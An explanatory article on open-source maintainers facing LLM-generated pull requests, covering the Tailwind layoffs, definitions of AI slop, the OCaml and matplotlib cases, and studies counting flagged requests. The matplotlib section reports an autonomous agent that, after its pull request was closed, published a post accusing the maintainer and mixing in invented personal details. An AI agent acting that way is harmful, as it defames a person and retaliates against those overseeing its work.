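# Open-source maintainers and LLM-generated pull requests after the Tailwind layoffs

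## The Tailwind layoffs and the complaint about pull requests

LLM-generated pull requests are proposed code changes written by a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text and code. Since 2025, maintainers of open-source projects, who decide which changes to accept, have complained that these requests arrive faster than they can review them. In January 2026, Tailwind Labs, a small Canadian company that makes a free and very popular tool for styling web pages, laid off three of its four engineers, and its founder, Adam Wathan, blamed AI. Some maintainers saw the layoffs and the backlog of pull requests as signs of the same decline.

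### How a project takes in outside work

An open-source project publishes its code under a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and redistribute it. Tailwind uses the MIT licence, which requires little more than that copies keep the copyright notice. The licence applies to copies, so it gives nobody the right to change the original, and the project's owners don't have to accept suggestions or even answer them. If they turn down a change, the person who proposed it can publish and maintain a separate version, called a fork.

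Most projects keep their code on a hosting site such as GitHub. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature usually starts by opening an issue, a public note that describes the problem and need not include code. A user who wants to make the change themselves copies the code, edits the copy and opens a pull request (PR), which shows the proposed changes line by line, with a description of why they are needed. Automatic tests may then run and catch some kinds of breakage, but they cannot determine whether the project should have the feature.

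A maintainer makes that judgement. They read the code, perhaps run it, and ask for corrections, sometimes over several rounds, before either merging the request, which makes it part of the project, or closing it. A request they close can take as long to review as one they merge. Merging also creates later work, because the maintainers, not the contributor, usually fix the code when it breaks.

Projects rarely pay contributors. Some maintainers draw a salary from a foundation or from a company that owns or depends on the project, but many are volunteers. Their review backlogs can grow even without AI-generated pull requests. In *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, spf13, who writes as a volunteer, describes a backlog of pull requests from people who understood the project and wrote tests. Each deserves an honest review, but spf13 has no time to give it.

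### What happened at Tailwind

CSS is the language that sets the colours, spacing and layout of web pages. Tailwind CSS is a framework that provides short, ready-made labels for developers to attach to parts of a page instead of writing the CSS themselves. For example, the label "mt-2" adds a small margin above an element. *Can Open Source Survive AI?*, published by Asimov's Addendum, compares Tailwind to flat-pack furniture kits. Tailwind was the most popular CSS framework in a 2025 survey of CSS users, with 51% of respondents using it, according to BetaKit's *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition*.

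The Tailwind framework is free, and Tailwind Labs made most of its money from Tailwind Plus, a collection of finished page components and templates. In *Tailwind CSS Announces 75% Layoffs as LLMs Reshape OSS Business Models*, Gooding (2026) gives the price as $299 for one person and $979 for a team of up to 25, paid once, with lifetime access to any later additions. The company's only real way of advertising Tailwind Plus was the free documentation that developers consulted while they worked.

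On 18 November 2025, a developer with the user name quantizor opened a pull request on the code of the Tailwind website. (Gooding gives that date; PPC Land's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75% of engineering team as AI impacts revenue* gives the 19th.) According to the request's description, which Walker copied out in the link post *feat*, the change would add an address, /llms.txt, that serves all of the documentation as one text file for LLMs to read. A coding agent, an LLM-based tool that edits code and runs tests with little human involvement, could then fetch the whole manual at once, and its user would have no reason to open the site.

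The request stayed open for seven weeks while commenters asked why nobody had merged it. Wathan had seen it and was deliberately leaving it alone. In a podcast interview, Tighten's *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding*, he explained that he was already worried about falling traffic, and that the file would be good for users but bad for the company. (He misremembers the request as having been open for about six months.) Over the Christmas break he made a proper financial forecast. Revenue had been falling so slowly that each month felt normal, and he had wrongly assumed it was levelling off. Gooding quotes him as saying that in about six months the company would have been unable to meet its payroll.

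On 6 January 2026 the company laid off three engineers. The next day, Wathan closed the pull request after one more comment demanding to know when somebody would merge it. Sebin's *Tailwind* reproduces the exchange at length. Wathan first replied that he had to work out how to make the business sustainable, that a file to help LLMs read the documentation would mean fewer visitors and so fewer customers, and that he might add it one day. One user objected that this put getting money from customers ahead of helping them. Wathan then disclosed the layoffs, which he blamed on "the brutal impact AI has had on our business", and gave two figures that journalists and bloggers repeated for months: traffic to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023, and revenue was down by close to 80%, although more people were using Tailwind than ever. Willison (2026) posted the central passages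 the same day. PPC Land reports that administrators had locked the discussion by 8 January.

The 75% figure refers to the engineering team, which lost three of its four members. PPC Land reports that three co-founders and one engineer remained at the company afterwards, and puts the earlier staff at eight, so the layoffs removed about two fifths of the staff. Wathan chose the percentage because he thought "3 people" would undersell the effect on such a small team. Some accounts soon left out that the figure covered only engineers. LeadDev's *What Tailwind teaches us about open source in the age of AI* (2026), for example, says the company laid off 75% of "its team".

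It is harder to establish how much of this AI caused. Wathan described two compounding effects to Tighten. Developers ask an LLM for page components they would once have bought, and they also ask it their questions about Tailwind, so fewer of them learn that Tailwind sells anything. Judging by his numbers, the lost traffic cannot be the whole explanation. If the remaining visitors had kept buying at the old rate, a 40% fall in traffic would have cut sales by about 40%, but revenue fell by about 80%. If both declines began in early 2023, as the interview implies, revenue per visit had fallen to about a third of its earlier level by the end.

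LLMs that produce free components would explain a drop in sales per visit, but so would other things. PPC Land points to shadcn/ui, a free component library that is built on Tailwind and competes with its paid products. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, the user Aurornis thought Tailwind was heading for trouble with or without LLMs. Commenting in kevlened's thread *Creators of Tailwind laid off 75% of their engineering team*, Aurornis compared the business to a gym that sells cheap lifetime memberships, fills up quickly and runs out of people to sell to, but still has to pay rent and wages. Timing alone is not enough to separate these causes, and Wathan is less categorical than his most quoted sentence suggests. He told Tighten that people had spun the story as one of jobs lost to AI, and that he did not think it was quite so black and white.

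Several companies came forward as sponsors after news of the layoffs broke, and in September 2026 the e-commerce company Shopify took over Tailwind Labs. In *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify*, Wathan promised that the framework would stay under the MIT licence and that the same team would keep maintaining it. The paid products are closed to new customers.

### An essay about an endless queue

*Will AI cannibalize open-source?* is a short, unsigned and undated blog essay by a maintainer. It quotes Wathan's disclosure, so it cannot be older than 7 January 2026. It opens with the maintainer's complaint that LLM-generated pull requests are "piling up in an endless queue of PRs to review", then defines open source as a movement that rests on human reciprocity, voluntary contribution and attribution. It presents Tailwind as an early warning and links the pull requests to the layoffs through incentives.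 It argues that people wrote and maintained free software because they got something in return, such as help, reputation or a living, and that AI is reducing those returns in several ways at once.

The essay packs a good many claims into a three-minute read:

- LLM-generated pull requests are becoming more common. They tend to be long and dense, with a single line of comment, and the work of understanding them lands on the maintainer.
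- Looking after unpaid projects was a heavy burden before AI, and the long-term incentives that kept people at it are now eroding.
- By training LLMs on open-source code, AI companies broke a social contract, though the training did not technically break the licences. They harvest value on a large scale and return little of it. The author's comparison is with the United Fruit Company.
- Attribution is more than courtesy, because it makes a reputation, helps people get hired and gives funders a reason to pay. When a model produces code in Tailwind's style without naming the source, the code survives and the rewards for writing it shrink.
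- Knowledge of a framework is losing its market value. Companies that depended on documentation and examples will suffer, and those that sell hosting, infrastructure or data will hold up much better.
- AI will write the code, sort the issues and review the pull requests, with human maintainers as final arbiters who take the blame for its mistakes. For this role the author borrows the phrase "accountability sink" from the writer Cory Doctorow.
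- Big projects with companies behind them, such as Linux and Kubernetes, will survive and matter more. Small unpaid ones are most at risk, and open source as a whole will have fewer hobbyists and more corporate control.
- More projects will close their source or write bans on training into their licences. Maintainers will require contributors to disclose AI use, tighten their templates for pull requests, or refuse LLM-generated ones altogether.

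There is a more hopeful passage as well. AI might let anybody with an idea build it, and might in time take over chores such as updating dependencies and patching security holes. But the author expects little from this until somebody solves what the essay calls the noise problem, and cites Daniel Stenberg, the creator of the data-transfer tool curl, on the flood of AI-generated bug reports his project receives. (Those are reports of supposed faults, not pull requests, though both use up a maintainer's attention.)

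The evidence for these claims varies. The author has seen the queue of pull requests grow, but the essay names no project and gives no count, so a reader cannot tell how many requests "endless" means. The Tailwind figures support the claim about companies that depend on documentation, though their cause is in doubt. The essay's point about training and attribution is an argument about fairness and incentives, which one company's falling sales do not settle. Most of the remaining claims are forecasts. At least one was modest, since the drawing-software project tldraw closed itself to outside code that same January.

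### Lost customers and crowded queues

Other writers made the same connection. *Death by a Thousand AI Pull Requests*, an Open Source Ready newsletter from the same weeks, treats the Tailwind layoffs and tldraw's decision as symptoms of one crisis. It also says, wrongly, that LLMs bypass Tailwind's "documentation paywall"; the documentation was free, which was how the company found its customers. Danjou's *Open Source Is Getting Used to Death* likewise cites Tailwind's numbers and the AI-generated noise that curl's maintainer has to deal with as examples of what is already happening.

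Tailwind's trouble was losing customers. Wathan did not report a flood of pull requests, from LLMs or anyone else. He closed a single pull request proposing a feature, saying that he could see its value but objected to what it would do to sales. He did not complain that a model had written it, and he was unlikely to, since he uses coding agents himself. He told Tighten that he now starts an agent from his phone, asks it for a new set of Tailwind classes with tests, and about ten minutes later finds a pull request that looks just as he would have written it. He knows the code base thoroughly and the additions follow an existing pattern, so he can judge the result almost at a glance, which a maintainer usually cannot do with a stranger's pull request.

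The complaint about queues is older than the layoffs. Saffron (2025), who works on the forum software Discourse, made it in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome*, published on 27 October 2025, ten weeks before Tailwind laid anyone off. Saffron argues that AI tools have made code easy to generate but not easy to review, so every half-finished request takes attention away from contributions that are nearly ready. Discourse was getting these requests even though it sells hosting, the line of business that the anonymous essayist expects to do well. In *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, Geerling, who manages more than 300 projects, many of them niche, also reports a rise in "AI slop" pull requests. Slop is the usual insult for AI output that looks competent, took little effort to make and leaves the checking to whoever receives it.

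So the two problems can occur separately. A hobby project with nothing to sell can get more pull requests than it can review, and a company that accepts no outside code can still lose customers to chatbots. They also call for different remedies. Banning LLM-generated pull requests would not have increased Tailwind's template sales, and merging the llms.txt file would not have lengthened anyone's review queue. The problems are connected because a company that loses revenue has less time for reviewing. Wathan told Tighten that he could not justify the time it would take to review the request and add it to the site, given the effect he expected it to have on the business. Losing three engineers also left the company with three fewer people who could review outside code. This link between revenue and reviewing time would exist even if contributors wrote all their code by hand.

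kevlened's Hacker News thread gathered 1,397 points and 802 comments, and much of the discussion was business advice. Commenters argued over whether Wathan should have charged a subscription, whether falling traffic means falling sales, and whether a stricter licence could make AI companies pay for what they train on. One developer who does search marketing on the side said traffic to four clients' sites had fallen by as much as 40%. Others compared Tailwind's components with the free ones from shadcn/ui, disputed whether LLMs write pages that blind people can use, or discussed universal basic income at length.

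Commenters hardly mentioned queues of LLM-generated pull requests. When they discussed pull requests, they nearly always meant the one that Wathan had closed. Some thought he was blocking a useful change out of self-interest. One suspected the contributor of using the request to slip his own software library into Tailwind's website, and the contributor replied that his first attempt without the library had been brittle. Another said that pestering a maintainer into adopting a library the contributor controls would be a good way for an attacker to start. A few came close to the maintainers' grievance, saying that anyone who contributes a change leaves the project's owners to maintain it. The user grokys, whose own hobby project had unexpectedly found tens of thousands of users, said that a popular project turns into "an unpaid job with really demanding customers". Volunteers carried that burden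 before LLMs could write pull requests.

In a forum thread titled *do LLMs destroy open source?*, one commenter treats Tailwind's way of earning money as a special case and names slop pull requests as the only thing about AI that free-software projects need to be wary of, but adds that somebody had to review code before LLMs existed too. Maintainers who complain have to answer that point, because they have always had bad pull requests to turn down. If the LLM-generated ones are worse, it must be because more of them arrive or because it is harder to tell that they are bad.

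## Which pull requests maintainers object to

*Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) lists three typical properties of AI slop of every kind, not only code. Slop has superficial competence, meaning that it displays a skill that would take real expertise without AI but has little substance or craft underneath. It involves asymmetric effort, because a simple prompt replaces nearly all the work a person would otherwise have to do. It is also mass-producible. Kommers and colleagues offer these properties as a family resemblance and doubt that anyone will ever draw an exact line around slop.

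A superficially competent pull request might have tidy code, a confident description and passing tests, but leave the real fault unfixed. Someone who has never used the project can get one from a coding agent in minutes, then do the same for another project. Lamb (2026), who helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a query engine for databases, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that one account opened 12 pull requests there in under three hours. Lamb also found accounts that had submitted more than 500.

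Kommers and colleagues, who were thinking mostly of pictures, videos and office memos, partly defend slop on the grounds that people want more content than humans can supply. Critics say this overlooks hidden harms such as the erosion of creative communities, and *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) reviews the dispute. The defence is weaker still for pull requests, because a maintainer has to check code before merging it, whereas a viewer can scroll past a bad video. Kommers and colleagues also compare the effort of making something with AI to the effort of making it without, while maintainers compare the sender's effort with their own. Baltes, Cheong and Treude make this second comparison in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), where they apply the three properties to software. In the 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts they analysed, a dominant complaint was that authors save time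 but reviewers have to spend more.

### Spam, errors and beginners

Baltes and colleagues point out that spam serves a commercial or criminal interest, whereas people can produce slop without any such motive, even while trying to help. Lamb thinks most of the people flooding DataFusion with pull requests mean well. Someone who tells an agent to find and fix bugs in open-source projects probably has no idea how that affects the maintainers.

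Slop doesn't have to contain hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a model, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. Daniel Stenberg reported in October 2026 that hallucinated security reports to curl had largely disappeared, but that accurate AI-assisted ones kept arriving in large numbers, often hundreds of lines long and repetitive. Stenberg does not count these as slop, because the problems they describe are real. Baltes, Cheong and Treude disagree in *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026). They call the padding in such reports slop, because it adds reading without helping anyone judge the finding. Stenberg has the better case under the definition they borrow from Kommers and colleagues, because a report of a real fault has substance, even though the padding still wastes the reader's time.

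A beginner's honest mistake usually looks like one, and the beginner put some effort into the patch. Lamb used to feel that anyone who had learned the Rust programming language, DataFusion and the project's procedures was owed a review, because the effort was evidence of commitment. When a beginner uses an LLM, the patch looks like an expert's, and the reviewer can't tell whether it took a week or a minute. A beginner who doesn't know that the generated code is wrong can send slop in good faith.

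Careful AI-assisted work may contain just as much generated code. Saffron distinguishes prototypes, which demonstrate an idea, from pull requests that are ready for review. A pull request is ready when its author has read every line, run the tests and will vouch for the result. Turning a prototype into one can take days of engineering. Saffron objects to people submitting prototypes as if they were finished, but doesn't mind whether they used AI. AI agents did most of the work on Saffron's own tool for running copies of Discourse.

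A maintainer can consistently use AI every day and still object to AI pull requests. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains a terminal emulator library, estimates in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that about 80% of the pull requests it receives involve AI, and finds that the fixes are now mostly in the right area. In the OpenStreetMap developer discussion *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, one participant quotes the policy of llama.cpp, a program for running LLMs. Its maintainers see no value in an entirely AI-generated pull request because they could generate the same code themselves, an objection that gets stronger as the models improve.

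Some maintainers think people give the "AI" label too much weight. *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026) is a post by a Perl maintainer who has AI draft changes and a human review each one before merging. The maintainer points out that the Perl community takes patches from strangers without asking whether they copied the code from a website, yet the word "AI" is enough to put a whole module's quality in question. "The code either works or it doesn't," the maintainer writes. But working code has never been enough to get a pull request merged, and maintainers now refuse a good deal of working code.

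### Working code that maintainers refuse

Lamb still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has, though he adds that human contributors commonly do the same. People who fixed a bug by hand had usually run into it, so their patch was at least weak evidence that someone needed the change. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, describes a different process, in which someone asks Claude to list interesting projects, find problems in them and then open pull requests, without needing to use any of the software.

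Patches of this kind can do damage even when each looks reasonable. Several contributors sent DataFusion one-off changes to how it plans nested queries. Each change handled a special case and introduced bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers eventually stopped accepting them and began work on a general design. A correct patch for an imaginary problem counts as slop only if "substance" includes a reason for making the change. Maintainers would say it does, since they will have to maintain the extra code.

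The OCaml case is harder to classify. In November 2025 the developer Joel Reymont submitted a pull request of more than 13,000 lines to the programming language OCaml. It made the compiler record debugging information in a standard format called DWARF, so that programmers could stop a running program at a chosen line and look at its variables. In the forum thread *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, Reymont says that he wrote none of the code. Claude wrote most of it, OpenAI's Codex reviewed it and wrote roughly the last tenth, and he spent several days steering them and refusing shortcuts. He also says that all the tests passed, that he could follow the implementation, and that people should bring any problems to him.

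Some of the files named Mark Shinwell as an author. Shinwell works on OxCaml, a separate project that had already added DWARF support to OCaml, and another OCaml contributor noticed that many of the files looked like copies of OxCaml's. When someone asked Reymont about the name, he replied, "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it." stein (2025) quoted the remark that month and commented, "Why are people like this?" An AI then compared the two sets of code and found no copying. Reymont says he requested the comparison, while 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request* attributes it to Shinwell. Either way, it is weak evidence, because the question was whether anyone should trust an AI's account of where the code came from.

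Gabriel Scherer, an OCaml maintainer, closed the request. According to 21CTO, he raised the legal ambiguity of a tool assigning copyright to real people, but most of his reasons had nothing to do with AI. Nobody had discussed the design beforehand. The project had too few reviewers for a change of that size and would have to maintain it for years, and no maintainer was willing to take the job on. OxCaml's developers were also already working on the same feature, which was not yet ready to bring into OCaml.

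Maintainers would have rejected a handwritten patch for the same reasons. But hardly anyone writes 13,000 lines by hand before asking whether the project wants them, because a refusal would waste months of work. With an agent, a refusal wastes a few days, and asking first can seem slower than writing the code. Reymont found that projects want thorough discussion and agreement before anyone submits an implementation, which he calls incompatible with the most efficient way of using AI. He quotes an unnamed participant in the pull request discussion who thought neither way of working was fundamentally wrong and attributed some of the confusion to OCaml's lack of a clear policy on AI. Reymont decided to have AI write him a Lisp compiler instead, so that he wouldn't have to bother anyone. The maintainers didn't want his pull request, but it is a stretch to call it slop. He had supervised the AI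 for days and offered to take responsibility for the result, and the feature apparently worked.

### When nobody is there to answer

Three months later, the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a Python plotting library, turned down a much smaller change. According to Willison, an account called crabby-rathbun had picked up an issue labeled "Good first issue" that described a minor speed improvement. The account belonged to "MJ Rathbun", an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people leave LLM agents working on their own computers with little supervision. Matplotlib requires any new code to have a human who can show that they understand it. Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, says that closing the pull request was routine.

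The agent then published a blog post that named Scott Shambaugh, accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and mixed personal details from the web with invented ones. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open pull requests. When the agent passed on a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. Nobody can check this account, so Shambaugh can only guess at what happened. He puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI.

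Like the Perl maintainer, the agent argued in its post that code should be judged on its merits, and it objected that Shambaugh had closed the request although nothing was wrong with the code. Shambaugh explains in his second post that he had found the improvement himself and could have made it in less time than he spent describing and benchmarking it. He left it undone so that a new programmer could learn by doing it and perhaps stay with the project. Even if an agent's code is good, the agent does not benefit from that lesson, and matplotlib does not gain a new contributor.

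The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would not have merged the change from anybody. A commenter on the blog objected that a human newcomer would have wasted time on it too, and that Shambaugh could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the patch on technical grounds. That objection is fair about the patch itself, but another commenter answered that a human could have learned from the feedback, which was the purpose of the exercise.

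Some contributors only relay messages between the maintainer and an LLM. De Icaza calls such a person a Promptsplainer. They get a confident explanation or a sprawling patch from an LLM, paste the maintainer's criticisms back into the chat, and post whatever comes out. This does no harm if the patch is good and nobody has a question. But a reviewer who has a question ends up prompting a chatbot through a stranger, when prompting it directly would be quicker. "They're literally just using you to do their job," one reviewer complains in the posts that Baltes and colleagues collected. Lamb now closes pull requests from prolific senders much more readily when the replies are clearly unedited agent output.

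The objection is to unedited AI text. De Icaza, who is Mexican and says he writes typo-ridden English, had an AI tool tidy up the post in which he complains about Promptsplainers. A contributor who understands a reviewer's question can likewise use AI to phrase the answer. Lamb salvaged a pull request that had long blocks of text in its comments by asking the author to read them and put them in their own words. After a few rounds, the change had shrunk from 1,526 added lines to 1,164.

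### The T-shirt spam of 2020

Every October the hosting company DigitalOcean runs Hacktoberfest, an event to encourage contributions to open source. In 2020 it offered a T-shirt to the first 70,000 people who made four pull requests to any public project on GitHub, according to the blog post *#Shitoberfest*. *Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest*, an account of DigitalOcean's response, attributes the surge of spam that followed to a viral YouTube video. To get the shirt, people edited a line of a project's introductory file or submitted changes with no content.

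By the afternoon of 1 October, maintainers had marked at least 4% of Hacktoberfest participants' pull requests as invalid or spam, according to DigitalOcean. The share was small, but the spam was spread unevenly. InfoQ's *hacked off hacktoberfest* (2020) quotes a maintainer who had helped close 11 spam requests on one repository that day, each of which notified the repository's 485 watchers. Projects had no way to decline until two days later, when DigitalOcean changed the rules so that maintainers had to opt in, according to an update to DeVault's complaint, *Spamtoberfest* (2020).

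In 2020, a free T-shirt was enough to produce a flood of spam pull requests without any AI, but they were easy to recognise. A maintainer could see at a glance that a one-word change to the introduction was worthless and close it. A patch from a coding agent may change several files and include tests and a plausible explanation, so the maintainer has to read it to find out whether it is any better. LLMs have made hopeless and useful contributions look alike at first sight, which partly answers the objection that maintainers always had bad requests to turn down.

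The reward has changed as well. Neil suspects that many senders want a busy GitHub profile to show employers, and maintainers at a Python conference told the organisation pyOpenSci much the same. The fifteen maintainers in *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) call the extreme form "karma farming", which means opening many pull requests on well-known projects to build up a profile. It existed before, but they say it now makes up a much larger share of the pull requests they receive. DigitalOcean could stop most of the people who opened pull requests to get a T-shirt by changing its rules, but no single company controls the reward for a good CV, which is available all year.

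### Why a rule against AI is hard to enforce

In the posts that Baltes and colleagues studied, some reviewers look for signs of generated code such as emojis in code comments, a comment on every step, a wordy style and odd characters. Others get a feeling after five minutes with a long change. All of these posts date from 2025 or earlier, and a contributor can remove every visible sign by asking the model to. Saffron thinks a maintainer can usually recognise a prototype submitted as finished work, but that a proper pull request made with AI help can be indistinguishable from a human one. The signs are therefore easiest to see in careless work, and a maintainer who relies on them will mostly miss the careful users of AI.

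Human work can also look AI-written. One of Wasser's maintainers told a contributor that their work looked as if AI had written it, then learned that the contributor had written it the night before. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) reports that people sometimes mistake human prose for a machine's, and that capable LLMs could not reliably identify slop. Using another model to make the judgment is therefore not an obvious solution.

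Asking contributors to disclose AI use also has limits. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that contributors had disclosed AI use in only 14% of the pull requests that maintainers flagged. The recorded reasons for flagging included "looks AI to me". Since the sample depends on maintainers' suspicions, some of the contributors who disclosed nothing may not have used AI. A maintainer in the OCaml forum thread *Rejecting AI-generated code* complains about contributors who hide their use of AI, and finds it harder to bear when they also show no respect for the time a review takes.

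A rule against any use of AI therefore falls most heavily on honest people. It turns away contributors who admit to using AI, even if they have checked every line, while someone who says nothing and cleans up the comments gets a review. The rule also misses bad pull requests that people write by hand. Saffron calls bans counterproductive and fundamentally unenforceable.

A ban on AI-generated code can still be useful without proof of who wrote a change. Maintainers can close any pull request, because nobody has a right to have one merged, and a ban can deter people who follow rules even if it never catches those who don't. A ban may also do more than save time. Saffron gives the example of Cloud Hypervisor, which refuses AI-generated code to avoid licensing risks. Careful checking by the contributor doesn't remove those risks. But a project that mainly wants fewer worthless requests would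 be using authorship, which it can't see, as a proxy for qualities it can check directly, such as whether the change has a purpose and whether the sender can explain it.

Baltes and colleagues therefore want projects to ask all contributors, whether or not they declare using AI, for evidence of what they checked by hand and how they tested their changes. A chatbot can write those answers too. For contributors who are new or whose earlier work had problems, they suggest a walkthrough in which the contributor explains the changed lines and how the tests show that the changes work. This would expose many Promptsplainers, but it takes up the maintainer's time as well as the contributor's.

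## How many there are and what the counts show

Nobody has counted LLM-generated pull requests directly, because nothing in a request reliably shows who or what wrote it. Researchers have instead relied on requests that maintainers labelled as slop, changes in the total number of requests, maintainers' estimates, and the signatures that some coding agents leave. The results range from 76 affected projects in 10,000 to a quarter of all submissions.

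### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Vanderose and two co-authors at the University of Namur, Hugo Raskin and Xavier Devroey, started with 10,000 of the most popular and mature software repositories on GitHub. (A repository holds a project's code.) Maintainers often rename or label pull requests they consider slop, so the researchers searched titles and labels for terms such as "slop" and "ai spam". The search ran to the end of July 2026 and produced 1,959 matches. One of the researchers read them all and removed 173 false positives, including cases where "slop" had nothing to do with AI, which left 1,786 pull requests in 76 repositories.

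The earliest dates from July 2024, and for about a year no month had more than five. The count reached 13 in September 2025 and 50 in October, was lower in November and December, then rose from 62 in January 2026 to a peak of 342 in May. It stayed nearly as high in June and July, at 327 and 335.

Part of this growth may come from wider use of the word "slop". A project that adopts a "slop" label can go from none to dozens without receiving any more requests, and the researchers admit that their figures may track the spread of the vocabulary as much as the spread of slop. They also can't tell how much they missed, because a bad request that a maintainer closes without relabelling never appears in the data, so they treat their total as a lower bound. The 76 repositories are the ones that use these words, and many of the other 9,924 may get slop but call it something else or not label it at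 all.

Half of the 76 repositories had four or fewer flagged pull requests. Hugging Face's transformers, a library for working with AI models, had 454, and click, a Python toolkit for writing command-line programs, had 291. Together these two account for about 42% of the dataset, so any overall percentage depends heavily on how their maintainers behave.

The flagged requests came from 1,074 accounts. The typical account had sent only one, and the busiest had sent 52. At click, 256 different people sent the 291 requests, so blocking repeat offenders would have spared its maintainers very little, although Lamb did find accounts with hundreds of pull requests.

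The requests were also mostly smaller than the complaints suggest. The median one changed two files and 37 lines, while the anonymous essay on open source describes LLM-generated pull requests as long and dense. The average was nearly 1,800 lines because a few requests were enormous, and one in twenty changed more than about 1,575 lines. The researchers compare these requests with a 2014 study of 166,884 pull requests in 291 projects, from before AI coding tools existed. The median request in that study also had one commit (a saved set of changes) and touched two files, so a maintainer could not have picked out the typical slop request by its size.

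In the 2014 data, maintainers merged about 85% of requests. Of the 1,786 flagged requests, they merged 11, closed 1,748 (97.9%) without merging and had left 27 open. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because maintainers presumably attach the "slop" label after they have decided to reject a request. The merge rate would be very low even if they had misjudged half of the flagged requests.

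Half of the unmerged requests closed within about six and a half hours of opening, though the mean was 3.25 days. The median request drew one comment from someone other than its author. These data can't measure the review burden, because the elapsed time includes hours when nobody was reviewing, and a maintainer could have spent ten seconds or an hour reading before commenting.

Two thirds of the flagged requests linked to an existing issue, so most senders were at least responding to something the project had written down. Senders disclosed AI use at the outset in 13.9% of requests and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. Only 4.1% of senders protested, in ways that ranged from denying they had used AI to lashing out at the maintainers. The researchers take this low number as some reassurance that maintainers were not mislabelling honest beginners, though a beginner whose first attempt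 is called slop may well leave without protesting.

### The reasons maintainers gave

The researchers read the comments on each request and sorted the reasons for flagging or closing it into categories. Of the 1,779 requests still online when they did the sorting, their table lists 439, or about 25%, with no stated reason. This contradicts their statement that maintainers and bots dealt with most of the requests without giving a reason, though they may have meant that "no reason" is the largest single entry. Two projects, transformers and click, account for 339 of the 439. In the other projects, about a tenth of the requests have no stated reason.

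The table's entries add up to 1,760, so at least 19 requests have no entry, and possibly many more, since a request could have several reasons. The unexplained share could be somewhat above a quarter, but nothing in the table suggests it is a majority. The table also doesn't support the paper's statement that maintainers closed most requests for breaking an AI policy or because of the author's profile, since those two reasons make up 235 entries, or 13%.

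The table below combines the reasons given by maintainers with the 160 that came from bots.

| Category | Entries | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 439 | A label or closure without any comment |
| Broken rules | 321 | Ignoring the contribution guidelines (167) or the AI policy (141); advertising, or using the project to try out AI tools (13) |
| Unreasonable changes | 248 | Changes that made no sense to the maintainer (122); inconsistent, poor-quality, oversized or tiny changes |
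| Judgement about AI | 180 | "Looks AI to me" (171); opposition to AI on principle (9) |
| Ignorance of the project | 159 | Changes with no value (92); imaginary faults or features nobody had discussed (46); taking over someone else's issue (16); trivial fixes (5) |
| Missing basics | 126 | No evidence of testing (77); failed builds (42); a signature left by an AI (7) |
| The contributor | 114 | A suspicious profile, such as a new account sending many requests (94); no reply to questions (20) |
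| Already done | 106 | Duplicates of an open request (76); issues already fixed (18); requests that another one replaced (12) |
| Wrong or dangerous code | 67 | Fixes that didn't fix the problem (64); suspected malicious code (3) |

Only 106 of the 1,321 stated reasons were that the code failed to build or fix the problem. Maintainers cited pointless changes, duplicates and rule violations much more often. That fits the complaint that much of this code works but nobody needs it. It doesn't prove that the code worked, though, because a maintainer who notices that the sender ignored the template has no need to keep looking for bugs.

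Only nine entries record opposition to AI on principle, although some projects ban AI-generated code outright, and a maintainer enforcing a ban would be counted under broken rules. "Looks AI to me" is far more common, but it is the weakest reason in the table because people misjudge who wrote something. A third of those entries came from bots, which some projects use to close suspected AI pull requests and invite any human author to return with proof of testing.

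### A small rise across 294 projects

In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked for AI's effect on the flow of all pull requests, whether or not anyone had called them slop. In the title, they compare the problem to a denial-of-service attack, which sends a server so many requests that it can't answer the real ones. They started with a directory of active projects that welcome newcomers and kept those with at least 5,000 stars (GitHub's public bookmarks), steady activity and a history starting in 2023 or earlier. This left 294 repositories, including large ones such as Kubernetes and Elasticsearch. They collected about 1.2 million pull requests and 820,000 issues from January 2023 to December 2025, excluding accounts whose names marked them as bots.

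Their statistical model estimates the normal weekly level of a measure, and how much it varies, from 2023 and 2024 data. It then projects that pattern into 2025 as if nothing new had happened. The estimated effect is the gap between this projection, called the counterfactual, and the real 2025 figures. Busier repositories count for more in the combined figures.

| Contributors | Extra pull requests a week | Change in number | Change in share merged |
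|---|---|---|---|
| All | 520 | +6.80% | −1.06% |
| Recurring | 497 | +6.91% | −3.45% |
| One-time | 25 | +5.84% | −18.18% |

The 520 extra requests a week add up to about 27,000 over the year, but average fewer than two a week for each of the 294 projects. Nearly all came from recurring contributors, defined as people who had submitted more than one pull request or issue to the same project. One-time contributors, the group people usually have in mind when they complain about drive-by requests, sent only 25 more a week than expected across all the projects, or on average about one more per project every twelve weeks.

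The term "recurring" covers a company's paid programmers and trusted volunteers, but also a stranger who sends three worthless patches in one afternoon and never returns. The figures therefore don't show that regulars caused the growth by using AI, or that strangers played no part in it.

The drop in acceptance is more striking. Maintainers merged about two fifths of the requests from one-time contributors, compared with the model's prediction of about half. By rough arithmetic, that left about 265 requests from this group unmerged each week instead of about 215. The extra 50 amount to one per project every six weeks, which is still a small number on average, but newcomers' chances of getting a request merged clearly got worse.

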